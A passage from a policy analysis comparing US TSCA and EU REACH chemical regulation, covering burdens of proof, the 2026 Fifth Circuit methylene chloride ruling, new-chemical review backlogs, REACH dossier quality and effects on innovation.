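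EPA's 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Unions and environmental groups sued because they thought the evaluation had left out some exposures, including those of people who live near facilities that use the solvent. EPA then reconsidered, according to *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*, an account by NRDC, one of the groups that sued. EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Revision to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Risk Determination* (2022) replaced the separate findings on each use with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. The agency also stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment.

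The 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. A solvent company, a paint company and the American Chemistry Council, the main industry association, challenged it. The Sierra Club also sued, seeking a stricter rule. This was the first challenge to the kind of rule the 2016 amendments require, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

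On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit sided with industry and threw out both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. It rejected the Sierra Club's petition and sent the matter back to EPA. Unlike in the 2026 asbestos case, the court considered EPA's evidence and found it inadequate.

The court objected, among other things, to EPA's single finding for the whole chemical. According to Jones (2026), *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use it wants to restrict. The amended law lets EPA regulate only as far as necessary to remove that risk. The court thought EPA had come too close to demanding almost no risk, without showing that each use needed such strict treatment.

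The court also held that substantial evidence did not support EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment. It questioned whether EPA had justified exposure limits far below those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. EPA's limit for an eight-hour average was 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25, and its limit for short exposures was 16, compared with OSHA's 125.

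The same air measurement can support a finding of danger or of safety, depending on what the agency assumes about respirators. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 20 parts per million of methylene chloride over an eight-hour shift, which is legal under OSHA's limit but ten times EPA's. A worker without a respirator breathes the full 20 parts per million. A worker whose respirator reduces the concentration to a twenty-fifth breathes 0.8, which is below both limits.

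The court seems right that EPA should look at uses separately. EPA had found in 2020 that six uses posed no unreasonable risk to health, and exposure from a sealed factory process is very different from that of a worker leaning over a bathtub. Judging the chemical as a whole also has some merit, because one person may be exposed in several ways that are each tolerable alone. The New York Attorney General (2025) and other states defended EPA's finding for the whole chemical in a brief supporting the agency.

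Some workers wear respirators, so assuming that nobody does exaggerates the risk to those workers. But EPA reported that some of the people who died had been trained and equipped, and a rule that assumes good equipment won't protect a worker who has none. It would have been better to estimate how many workers use respirators and how well they fit. Employers are in the best position to know this, but EPA loses if the answer is missing.

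*The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) draws a similar conclusion for future rules. EPA must support its decisions with substantial evidence, a stricter test than courts apply to most federal regulations, and it cannot dismiss information in its files without a robust justification. Bergeson's firm specializes in chemical regulation, and this seems a fair reading of the decision. For a chemical with 53 uses, EPA may have to make a separate case for each. If the evidence on a use is inconclusive, companies can continue that use. Even without the "least burdensome" test, EPA can lose in court over its finding of risk or the strictness of its limits.

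In May 2025, after a change of administration, EPA also told the court that it was reconsidering two legal positions from its earlier brief and would not argue for them: the finding for the whole chemical and the assumption about protective equipment (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The result therefore reflects more than the strength of the evidence, because when a government agency has the burden of persuasion, a restriction depends on each new administration being willing to defend it.

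The retreat extended to another solvent, perchloroethylene. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit paused a challenge to EPA's perchloroethylene rule so that the agency could revise the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025), the parts under revision included a workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million.

Other judges have faulted EPA for doing too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA had not adequately addressed exposure through waste, recycling and sewage. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* explains that the rule stayed in force because the parties had asked the court not to strike it down. By contrast, companies no longer have to follow the methylene chloride rule's bans or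 exposure limits, although OSHA's limits still apply. Hitchcock's *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* (2026), written for the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, says the methylene chloride ruling came after 12 years of EPA work on the chemical.

### Waiting for a new chemical's finding

For a new chemical, a delay by EPA has the opposite effect, because the company can't sell it until EPA acts. GAO reported in 2023 that from 2017 through 2022 EPA typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. GAO attributed missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning. In May 2025 EPA counted more than 504 new-chemical reviews past the legal deadline and announced that it would move more than 130 scientific and technical staff to the office responsible, although that office also had over 12,000 pesticide reviews waiting.

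The 90-day deadline has little force. If EPA misses it, the agency must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, but it must still complete the review. Companies often agree to suspend the review period because EPA may restrict the chemical if it has to decide without enough information.

Chemical companies argue that waiting for EPA's finding slows innovation and that they sometimes launch products abroad first. The delays are well documented, and a company that can't tell whether a review will take three months or two years will have trouble promising a product to a customer. It is harder to say how many products the reviews drove abroad, because most of the evidence comes from companies that want faster reviews and are describing their own plans. A manufacturer may also launch in Asia because its largest customers are there. Still, some losses seem likely, and they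 could include harm to health. If a new solvent would replace a more toxic one, people keep using the old one during the review.

Health and environmental groups have the opposite complaint, that EPA clears chemicals too easily. Their best evidence comes from several EPA scientists, who publicly alleged in 2021 that managers had changed assessments of new chemicals, or pressed them to do so, to make the chemicals look safer. EPA's inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists for expressing scientific disagreement. That is serious, but it doesn't establish how many of the assessments were wrong or whether anyone was harmed.

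The dispute has continued under the current administration. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two groups asked the Ninth Circuit to review EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. A lawsuit is weak evidence of a bad review, since advocacy groups would sue over some good ones too. But it gives a court the chance to check whether EPA had reasons for its finding, which was often impossible before 2016 because there was no finding to challenge.

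Both complaints could be true. An office with too few scientists will fall behind, and managers who want to catch up may push the scientists to look less closely.

### The 2026 drafts

Both chambers of Congress held hearings in early 2026 on draft bills to amend TSCA. The wording of the test for new chemicals was among the most important differences between the drafts. The House draft used a "more likely than not" standard, while the Senate draft used "not likely to present", the phrase already used for approvals without restrictions.

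Suppose EPA's scientists think there is a 30 percent chance that a new solvent presents an unreasonable risk, and no further data are available. Under the present law, EPA could find that the solvent "may present" such a risk and restrict it. It could not do so if it had to find the risk more likely than not. Whether the solvent is "not likely to present" the risk is more debatable, because some reviewers would call a 30 percent chance unlikely and a cautious one could reasonably refuse to.

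By the calculation for unlabeled tools, a threshold of 50 percent makes sense only if the harm from a bad chemical is about as large as the benefit of a good one. That could be true of a mild skin irritant, but it is a poor assumption for a chemical that may cause cancer and whose benefit is a slightly better adhesive. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold should be 10 percent. A "more likely than not" test would therefore return to EPA much of the burden that Congress moved to companies in 2016, even if companies still had to wait for a finding.

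The proposals also included tiered review, in which chemicals of less concern get a shorter assessment. This could save a lot of time if EPA can sort chemicals correctly at the start. However, EPA would have to sort them using the same limited information that makes a full review slow. A chemical with good test results is easy to assign to the shorter assessment, but an untested one may look harmless only because nobody has studied it.

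Another was the use of third-party assessors, outside experts who would do part of the evaluation. They could help make up for the staff that EPA has trouble hiring. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may not be hired again. EPA could remove most of that incentive by choosing the assessor itself and billing the company. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice bad work.

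Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress postponed the amendments as the November elections approached, without passing either draft. The 2016 law allowed EPA to recover up to about a quarter of the program's costs through fees, but the authority to charge them was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended that authority to December 11.

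Congress could still renew the fees before the end of the year. Aidala (2026) wrote in November, in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, that this was possible because the fees bring in revenue, but that the deal would probably not include larger changes to TSCA. Democrats won both chambers in the elections, so supporters of the 2026 drafts would have to start again in a Congress with different leaders.

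### How review becomes a queue

Funding matters more under default-deny than it did under the old law, because a shortage of EPA reviewers now delays new chemicals. Before 2016, a shortage let more of them reach the market without a close look. Suppose an agency receives 500 notices a year and has the staff to review 400. After five years, 500 notices are waiting, and a company that submits a new one will wait fifteen months. If the agency then hires enough staff to review 500 a year, the queue stops growing, but every company still waits a year. To clear the queue, the agency needs more capacity than it will need afterward, which is hard to fund on short extensions.

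A queue like this also weakens the incentive to test, and that incentive is the best argument for default-deny. If a company with excellent data waits fifteen months behind companies with none, it gains much less from testing early. It may do better to submit a notice with little data, keep its place in line and run tests only if EPA asks for them. Reviewers then do more work on each notice, which makes the queue longer.

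The order in which EPA reviews notices is therefore a policy choice. In September 2025 EPA began giving priority to new chemicals for data centers. That may be good industrial policy, but it favors chemicals for their intended use rather than for the evidence that they are safe. EPA could instead review well-documented notices first, or require a basic set of test results before a notice enters the queue. Either change would keep the cautious default and give companies a stronger reason to supply evidence. Requiring tests would also deter some companies that have a harmless chemical but little money.

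## REACH registration: no data, no market

Under REACH, a company has to submit safety data before it sells a chemical in quantity, whether or not anyone suspects the chemical is dangerous. The law took effect in June 2007 and covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones. A German company that had sold a solvent for forty years had to produce a file on it or stop selling it.

In *Jumping the Pond*, Sachs (2009) called American chemical regulation a lapdog and REACH a pit bull. He expected the European law to reward research, because companies now needed toxicity data to enter a market worth €537 billion a year. Companies did produce a lot of data, as he predicted, but much of it was weak.

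### How a company registers

A company that makes or imports a tonne (about 2,205 pounds) or more of a chemical in a year must register it. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten importers that bring in 900 kilograms each don't have to register. To register, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier that identifies the chemical, describes its production and uses, gives guidance on safe handling and summarizes studies of its effects.

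The data requirements grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Volume is a crude measure of danger, since a few tonnes of one chemical can do more harm than thousands of tonnes of another. But a company can find its volume in its own sales records, so nobody has to estimate how many workers breathe the vapor before asking for a test, the step that stalled EPA's test rules.

Companies that sell the same chemical normally file together. A lead company submits the shared studies, and the others refer to them and pay part of the cost. If a suitable study on vertebrate animals already exists, a newcomer is not allowed to repeat it, and the owner has to share it for a fair price. Each company still needs its own registration, so there are several times as many registrations as chemicals.

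Existing chemicals came into the system in stages. Companies had until late 2010 to register those above 1,000 tonnes, along with some known hazards at lower volumes. The deadline was May 2013 for chemicals above 100 tonnes and May 2018 for the rest. Sales of existing chemicals continued in the meantime, but a new chemical needed a registration before its first sale.

ECHA checks that each dossier is complete, and if it raises no objection within three weeks, the company can start selling. ECHA does not reach a conclusion about safety at registration, whereas in the United States a company with a new chemical must wait until EPA does. Under REACH, the company bears the burden of producing evidence, but for most chemicals the authorities still bear the burden of persuasion, since they have to demonstrate an unacceptable risk before restricting one. (For the chemicals of highest concern, companies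 need a separate authorization.) REACH registration is therefore close to the mixed rule described earlier for agent tools.

### One solvent at two volumes

Suppose a company invents a solvent and sells 5 tonnes of it a year. Its dossier must include physical properties such as the melting point and flammability, plus the items in the middle column below. If sales grow to 50 tonnes, the company must add those in the right column.

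| Subject | At 5 tonnes a year | Added at 50 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and eyes | Irritation and skin allergy | Further tests if the first ones settle nothing |
| A single large dose | By mouth | By skin contact or breathing |
| Repeated doses | Nothing | A 28-day study, usually in rats |
| Genetic damage | Mutations in bacteria | Chromosome damage and mutations in mammalian cells |
| Reproduction | Nothing | A screening study, usually in rats |
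| Living things in water | Water fleas and algae | Fish, and the microbes that treat sewage |
| Fate in the environment | Whether it breaks down readily | Whether it reacts with water or binds to soil |

At 50 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety assessment, including whether the solvent persists in the environment and builds up in food chains. The 28-day study is probably the most important addition, because the dossier for a solvent registered at 5 tonnes doesn't have to include any test of repeated exposure, even though a worker may use the solvent every day.

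Above 100 tonnes, the dossier must include longer studies, some of them on effects on pregnancy. Because these studies use many animals, the company sends ECHA a proposal before running them. The agency usually agrees. In 2014 it accepted 112 proposals unchanged, modified 16 and rejected one, according to CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*.

Instead of running a test, the company can use existing results, a computer model or a study of a similar chemical if it can justify doing so. For many existing chemicals sold at 1 to 10 tonnes, the law requires only data on the physical properties unless there are signs of a hazard.

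In 2007 GAO compared REACH with TSCA, as TSCA then stood, by counting the items of information that companies might have to provide.

| Program and yearly volume | Physical properties | Human health | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, existing chemical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TSCA, new chemical, 100 tonnes or more | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| EPA's voluntary High Production Volume Challenge, 454 tonnes or more | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
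| REACH, 1 tonne or more | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| REACH, 10 tonnes or more | 17 | 12 | 7 | 36 |
| REACH, 100 tonnes or more | 17 | 15 | 16 | 48 |
| REACH, 1,000 tonnes or more | 17 | 16 | 21 | 54 |

These are upper limits, because some items don't apply to some chemicals. The 14 items for new chemicals under TSCA are only those that companies generally supplied if EPA asked. The totals also make the lowest REACH band look more demanding than it is, since 14 of its 22 items are physical properties. A solvent's boiling point is useful to a fire inspector but is little help in judging whether the solvent causes cancer.

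### The data that appeared

By the final deadline in 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* These covered about 21,500 chemicals. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) reports that the last stage brought in 32,515 registrations for 10,708 chemicals, all at 1 to 100 tonnes. By contrast, EPA ordered tests on about 200 existing chemicals in its first three decades under TSCA.

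Those numbers aren't strictly comparable, because many registration dossiers rely on old studies or on studies of other chemicals instead of new tests. Still, the difference is so large that the burden of producing evidence must explain much of it. European companies had to submit the data they had and look for what was missing, and the agency didn't have to write a rule for each chemical first.

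ECHA publishes summaries of the studies online for free, but the full reports usually stay with the companies that paid for them. A reader can see what a 28-day study found, for example, but often can't reanalyze the raw results. GAO noted that REACH lets companies keep less information secret than TSCA did. Companies generally can't hide a chemical's trade name or the guidance on using it safely. Sachs expected the published data to help American regulators too, whether or not Congress changed TSCA.

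Regulators have used the data to clear chemicals as well as to pursue them. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 chemicals whose registered volume had recently passed 100 tonnes, and found that 18 might need restriction or a formal hazard classification (ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)). It also finished three assessments that had been waiting for results from companies, and in all three the new data supported taking no further action for now. A company with a harmless product benefits from a system that can reach that conclusion.

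### Complete dossiers with gaps in them

The first check on a dossier looks for missing entries. The law explicitly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. Software does much of the checking, and staff manually reviewed 31 percent of dossiers in 2025. ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers that year. It sent 639 requests for changes and refused registration in 151 cases, or about 1 percent, including some where the company hadn't paid its fee.

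The maker of the solvent at 50 tonnes may not want to pay for the reproductive toxicity study. It can instead find a published study of a similar molecule, write a paragraph explaining the similarity and enter that result. This is read-across, as in the voluntary American program. The entry now contains a study, so the dossier is complete and the company can sell the solvent. It takes a toxicologist to judge whether the two molecules are similar enough for the result to apply, and ECHA doesn't have to make that judgment before the solvent goes on sale.

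A specialist may examine the dossier years later in a compliance check. If the comparison is weak, ECHA orders the company to supply the missing information by a deadline. The company usually keeps selling in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, ECHA notifies the member state's enforcement authorities, who decide what to do.

Some gaps arise because a dossier goes out of date. Companies are supposed to update it when they learn something new or when their volumes or uses change. Hammon's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* reports that, according to a study for ECHA, many failed to do so because they didn't know about the duty, weren't sure who was responsible or lacked the staff. Other dossiers cover a chemical but not the form in which people are exposed to it. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) describes a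 severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms, very fine particles that can behave differently in the body from the same material in bulk.

So "no data, no market" keeps out a chemical with no dossier far more reliably than a chemical with a bad one. A computer can easily detect an empty field, but it takes an expert to spot a bad argument in a completed one, and a careless company can fill in the field nearly as cheaply as a careful one. The label on `delete_file` has the same weakness.

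### How many dossiers fall short

In 2016 ECHA opened 183 new compliance checks, and 168 of them led to requests for more information. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) describes this as roughly 91 percent of evaluated dossiers lacking "crucial" information. ECHA mostly chose dossiers in which it expected to find important gaps, so this figure can't be generalized to all dossiers.

ECHA's selection in 2025 shows how strong this effect can be. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations* lists the targets: serious hazards of high-volume chemicals, chemicals that might belong to a worrying group, and companies that had left a joint filing to submit data on their own. ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left, and almost all were deficient. A company may leave for a legitimate reason, such as a dispute over price, or to avoid paying for a study.

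Two German federal agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Federal Environment Agency, reviewed about 1,800 dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes. Their reviews are a better guide to the ordinary dossier because they did not single out suspicious ones. The agencies judged roughly a third of the answers on important health and environmental questions to be inadequate. Many other answers relied on read-across or on reasons for skipping a test, and the agencies could not judge them without closer study. A third is much better than 91 percent, but these were the chemicals with the largest volumes, made by the companies that could best afford to test them.

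After criticism of this kind, the EU raised ECHA's minimum target for compliance checks from 5 percent of dossiers in each volume band to 20 percent. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 23 percent of all dossiers and 34 percent of those for chemicals at 100 tonnes or more, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). Between 2021 and 2025, it issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 items of information, an average of five to six per decision (ChemRadar).

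In 2025, ECHA's 214 checks covered 196 chemicals. At that rate, checking the 21,500 chemicals registered by 2018 would take about 110 years. That is much better than the thousands of years implied by the American pace, and ECHA sensibly starts with the larger volumes. But a company with a weak dossier for 5 tonnes of solvent can reasonably expect nobody to read it closely for a long time. In a June 2026 announcement, which Certifico (2026) reproduces, ECHA still named data quality and late updates among the main problems with the law.

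### What registration cost

In 2003 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, forecast that the planned rules would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years. It forecast a total of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion when it included the industries that buy chemicals. The chemical industry's share averages about €210 million a year, or 0.04 percent of the annual sales figure that Sachs gives.

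In its 2018 review, published shortly before the last deadline, the Commission estimated the cost of registration at roughly €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion. The forecast was therefore about right or somewhat low, depending on how much the last deadline added. It was not too low by a factor of ten, as it would have been if industry warnings about ruinous costs had been correct.

An industry average is a poor guide to what a small company pays, however. ECHA's original fee for a joint registration ran from €1,200 in the lowest volume band to €23,250 in the highest, with discounts for smaller firms. Studies and preparing the dossier often cost far more. Suppose five companies in the 10-to-100-tonne band split a €250,000 data package equally, paying €50,000 each. In the first year, that is about €560 per tonne for a company selling 90 tonnes, but about €4,200 per tonne for one selling 12. The smaller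 company may have to drop the product because it can't afford the data.

Splitting the cost of the data in proportion to sales would help small companies, though companies would then have to reveal their sales to competitors or pay someone to keep the figures confidential. The law already helps somewhat by making a company pay only for the data required at its own volume. A small seller of a chemical that others produce in large volumes doesn't have to buy the long animal studies.

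The fee discounts raise the burden-of-proof problem on a smaller scale. A company declares that it is small and pays the reduced fee, and ECHA checks afterward. In 2025 the agency completed 408 of these checks, about a year after the registrations. From February 5, 2027, companies will have to go through the size check beforehand (ECHA). The change should save the agency from pursuing companies for unpaid fees but add some paperwork for every honest small firm.

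### Animal testing

Animal testing was a large part of the argument about what REACH would require. In 2009 the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated in the journal *Nature* that REACH would use 54 million vertebrate animals and cost €9.5 billion over ten years. Official estimates were about a twentieth as many animals and a sixth as much money.

Companies registered less than a third of the 68,000 chemicals that Hartung and Rovida had assumed as a minimum. The assumption seemed reasonable at the time because companies had just pre-registered more than 140,000. Pre-registration entitled companies to the later deadlines, and because it was free, they listed chemicals they might never sell. For the chemicals they did register, they used read-across and old studies wherever they could.

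Knight and colleagues counted about 2.9 million animals actually used in studies of repeated doses, reproduction and development by the end of 2022. Further studies then in progress or planned were expected to use another 1.3 million. The 2.9 million is far below 54 million, but over twenty times the 127,000 animals that the American voluntary program used for fewer chemicals and simpler tests.

These numbers are uncomfortably connected to the quality of dossiers. In a companion article in 2023, Rovida, Hartung and colleagues reported that ECHA had rejected about three-quarters of the read-across arguments it examined in compliance checks. Every rejection can lead to a new animal study. Stricter reviews would therefore leave fewer data gaps but kill more rats, sometimes to confirm what data on a similar chemical had suggested. Better methods that don't use animals could ease this conflict,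 and ECHA now puts a fair amount of effort into developing them. But regulators still depend mainly on animal studies to assess effects on pregnancy or fertility.

### Britain's second registration

When the United Kingdom left the EU's chemical system at the end of 2020, Great Britain copied REACH into its own law, while Northern Ireland stayed under the EU version. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lost access to ECHA's full database, so companies that had already registered in Europe would have to register again and bear the cost of supplying the same proof twice.

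Companies couldn't simply reuse their EU files in Britain, because many had bought the right to use shared studies only for EU registration, and the owners could charge again for British use. The British government estimated that the industry would spend around £2 billion to build a second database. Most of this would pay for permission to show British officials data that European officials already had, and hardly any would pay for new knowledge about chemicals.

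The government let existing registrations carry over with basic information and set deadlines of 2023, 2025 and 2027 for the full data. It then moved the deadlines to 2026, 2028 and 2030, and in 2025 it proposed moving them again, to 2029, 2030 and 2031. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* says that most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data because of these transitional rules.

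Postponement saved companies money and probably did little to reduce safety in Britain at first, because anyone can read ECHA's public summaries. It also left HSE with a register it could barely use to check anything. HSE could fix this by accepting the European data, but it would have to either trust ECHA's checks or get access to the underlying studies, and the companies that own those studies would want to be paid. A country that requires proof of safety should decide early whose proof it will accept.

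### The revision that never came

The European Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. One idea its officials presented in 2025 was to limit registrations to ten years. Companies would then have to renew their registrations to keep selling, so a company with an out-of-date dossier would eventually lose access to the market.

This would have been a good way to deal with neglected files, because updating them, a duty companies often ignored, would have become a condition of sale. It would have done less about weak files. If renewal meant passing the same completeness check, the solvent maker could submit the same doubtful study every ten years. If companies renewed all 90,000 registrations from the phase-in, ECHA would also receive an average of 9,000 dossiers a year on top of the roughly 14,000 it handles now. Staff processing renewals couldn't also examine read-across arguments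 unless the agency got money to hire more people.

On September 26, 2025, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of the proposed revision. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law, because companies needed legal certainty. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the registration procedure appear to have been dropped, along with a plan to make companies register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. Dropping the procedural changes would rule out the ten-year limit.

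Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. That is evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show whether the revision was a good idea. European chemical makers were facing high energy prices and foreign competition, and a revision could have left them uncertain about the rules for years.

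The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes, including the lists of required tests, without a new law. It could ask for more data on chemicals sold in small volumes, which might affect the 5-tonne solvent more than anything in the abandoned revision. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reports that, as of September 1, 2026, it was not clear which changes the Commission would pursue. A mixture assessment factor would allow for people's exposure to many chemicals at once, whereas REACH mostly considers them one at a time.

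More demanding annexes would do nothing about companies that don't register at all. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, describes an enforcement project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 controls in 29 countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Inspection is even harder when foreign sellers send parcels directly to consumers. A European manufacturer that has paid €50,000 for its share of a dossier may compete with an importer that has paid nothing, and every test added to the dossier widens the importer's advantage unless customs officers can stop the shipment.

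## Old and new chemicals in Europe: what testing rules did to innovation

Before REACH, European law regulated a chemical according to when it came on the market. Substances on the market by September 1981 were classed as existing, and the official list of them had 100,106 entries. Companies had to test any later substance, classed as new, before selling more than 10 kilograms of it a year. By 2001 they had notified the authorities of about 2,700 new substances, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), which proposed REACH. Existing substances made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. The authorities had picked about 140 of these for a full risk assessment and finished only a few.

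Like EPA, the European authorities had to prove that an existing substance might present a serious risk before they could demand tests on it, but they needed test results to prove this.

### A tax on replacement

A new chemical needed more tests as its volume grew. The European Commission estimated that the basic set, required at 1 tonne a year, cost about €85,000. Suppose a company invents a degreaser and expects to sell 2 tonnes a year for five years. The tests add €8.50 to the cost of each kilogram. At 8 tonnes a year, they would add about €2.10. An old, untested degreaser doesn't carry this cost, so the new one has to be better or cheaper to make by that amount before customers have a reason to switch. The added cost per kilogram is highest for products sold in small volumes, as most new products are at first.

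Testing could also make the new degreaser look worse. About 70 percent of the new substances that companies tested turned out to be dangerous in some way, from causing skin allergies to causing cancer, and had to carry a warning label. The authorities couldn't properly classify most existing substances because they lacked the data. A buyer comparing two cans might therefore choose the one without a warning, even though the only difference was that someone had tested the other.

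There was a reasonable case for starting with new chemicals, because laboratories couldn't have tested 100,000 substances at once and nobody yet depends on a product that isn't on sale. But the exemption for old chemicals had no end date, and after twenty years some companies couldn't tell which rule applied to them. In one inspection project covering 1,400 substances at 178 companies, the companies couldn't classify about 30 percent of the substances as new or existing.

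### Counting new chemicals on two continents

Shortly before the Commission published its paper, the journalist Cordes reported that companies had notified 2,700 new substances in 18 years, or 150 a year, compared with an expected total of 20,000. In the United States, GAO reported in 2007 that companies had started making about 20,000 new chemicals since 1979, or roughly 700 a year. Industry size doesn't explain the gap, since the EU had 31 percent of world chemical production in 1998 and the United States had 28 percent.

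The two counts measure different things, however.

| | EU before REACH | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When a company had to give notice | When sales reached 10 kilograms a year | Before making any amount |
| Tests on a new chemical | Required, and more at higher volumes | Only if EPA demanded them |
| What the total counts | Chemicals notified for sale | Chemicals that companies had started to make |
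| Synthetic polymers | Existing ones listed under their building blocks | Needed a notice unless EPA exempted them |
| Very small volumes | Not counted below 10 kilograms | Often exempt and counted separately |

Polymers probably inflate the American figure, because a company that combined two familiar building blocks into a new plastic could add a chemical to the American total but not to the European one. Exemptions lower the American figure. By 2005 EPA had granted about 11,000 exemptions from the normal notice, 7,888 of them for low volumes, and GAO did not count these as new-chemical notices. Many of the exempted chemicals would have needed a notice in Europe if sales had passed 10 kilograms.

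Europe's list of existing substances was also broader because it included food additives and the active ingredients of drugs and pesticides, which American law handles separately. Neither list is a count of the chemicals in use. EDF (2009), the environmental group formerly called Environmental Defense, noted that the American inventory had grown to about 84,000 entries, while companies made or imported fewer than 7,000 chemicals in amounts above 25,000 pounds a year. A chemical that nobody had sold for years could keep its privileged status as an existing substance.

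These differences make the ratio of nearly five to one unreliable, but they probably don't account for all of it. Industry executives told Cordes that an American notification for a low-volume chemical cost about €25,000 and took 18 weeks. They wanted cheaper rules in Europe, but *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (2002) also found that comparisons with other industrialized countries suggested that the European system discouraged innovation. The Commission admitted that its notification rules had hindered the development of new and often safer chemicals.

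Americans got more new chemicals partly because companies didn't have to test them. A count also treats a slightly different dye as equal to a much safer flame retardant, so America's 700 a year may have been worth less than five times as much as Europe's 150.

### One threshold for both

REACH raised the threshold for new chemicals from 10 kilograms to 1 tonne a year and applied it to old ones too. It also made research easier. The old rules allowed up to 100 kilograms for research and development, normally for a year if a company was working on a production process. Under REACH, a company can notify ECHA of a development project and work on the chemical for five years without registering it, even above a tonne.

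The advantage of existing substances shrank slowly. Companies got no extra time to register new substances, as ECHA explains, but had until as late as 2018 to register existing ones. Many existing substances still need less data at low volumes. Even identical tests would favor an established product, because its owner can spread the cost over more sales. If a company sells 500 tonnes of an old degreaser a year and its tests cost €250,000, the tests add 10 cents a kilogram over five years, compared with €8.50 for the small newcomer.

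In economic theory, REACH could either encourage or discourage innovation. Products below a tonne became cheaper to launch, and those above a tonne faced rivals that now had to pay for data as well. If a company withdrew an old chemical because of the cost, its customers would want a replacement. But chemists who had to prepare dossiers would have less time to invent new chemicals.

The optimistic view draws on the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that strict environmental rules can push companies to innovate and give them a head start over foreign rivals. Heyen (2012), in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, cites earlier work finding that Porter's predictions are unlikely to hold for chemicals. Before REACH passed, the consultancy KPMG studied its likely effects on cars, electronics, flexible packaging and inorganic chemicals.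 KPMG also doubted that the law would spur innovation, as Times Higher Education reported in *REACH unlikely to be catalyst for innovation, finds impact assessment*.

### What companies reported

In the Commission's first survey on the subject, 63 percent of respondents said REACH could divert resources from innovation, according to CHEManager's *Cefic Leader Concerned REACH Stifles Innovation* (2012). A company could agree with that without having moved any staff away from innovation. The Commission's 2013 review reported that REACH had a positive impact on innovation, according to a European Parliament summary.

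The fullest survey is the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). Consultants interviewed 1,076 firms by telephone, collected 566 responses online and held longer interviews with 56 firms. The survey focused on 2010 to 2013, when firms were preparing for the second registration deadline.

About 26 percent of firms in the telephone survey linked REACH to more research and development, but only 8 percent of firms in the online survey did. The consultants could not explain the difference, though the online group seemed to know the law better. About a fifth of firms in both surveys reported launching products or services because of what they learned from complying. The consultants followed up with 83 firms, and of the 28 that replied, only six had realized a business opportunity. One had launched flame retardants to replace a hazardous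 one, and another had used the research exemption to turn a by-product into a product.

The burdens on firms were easier to find. A little over half of the online respondents had not moved any research staff or money to registration work. Of 75 firms that had moved research staff, 36 percent said they had moved less than a tenth of them, and 4 percent said more than half. Of 196 firms that answered a question about how long it took to bring a product to market, 54 percent reported no change and 35 percent reported delays, about half of them longer than six months.

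In small companies, the person who fills in the dossier is often also the chemist and the owner, so a few months of paperwork can stop research altogether. A large manufacturer can hire someone to do the paperwork.

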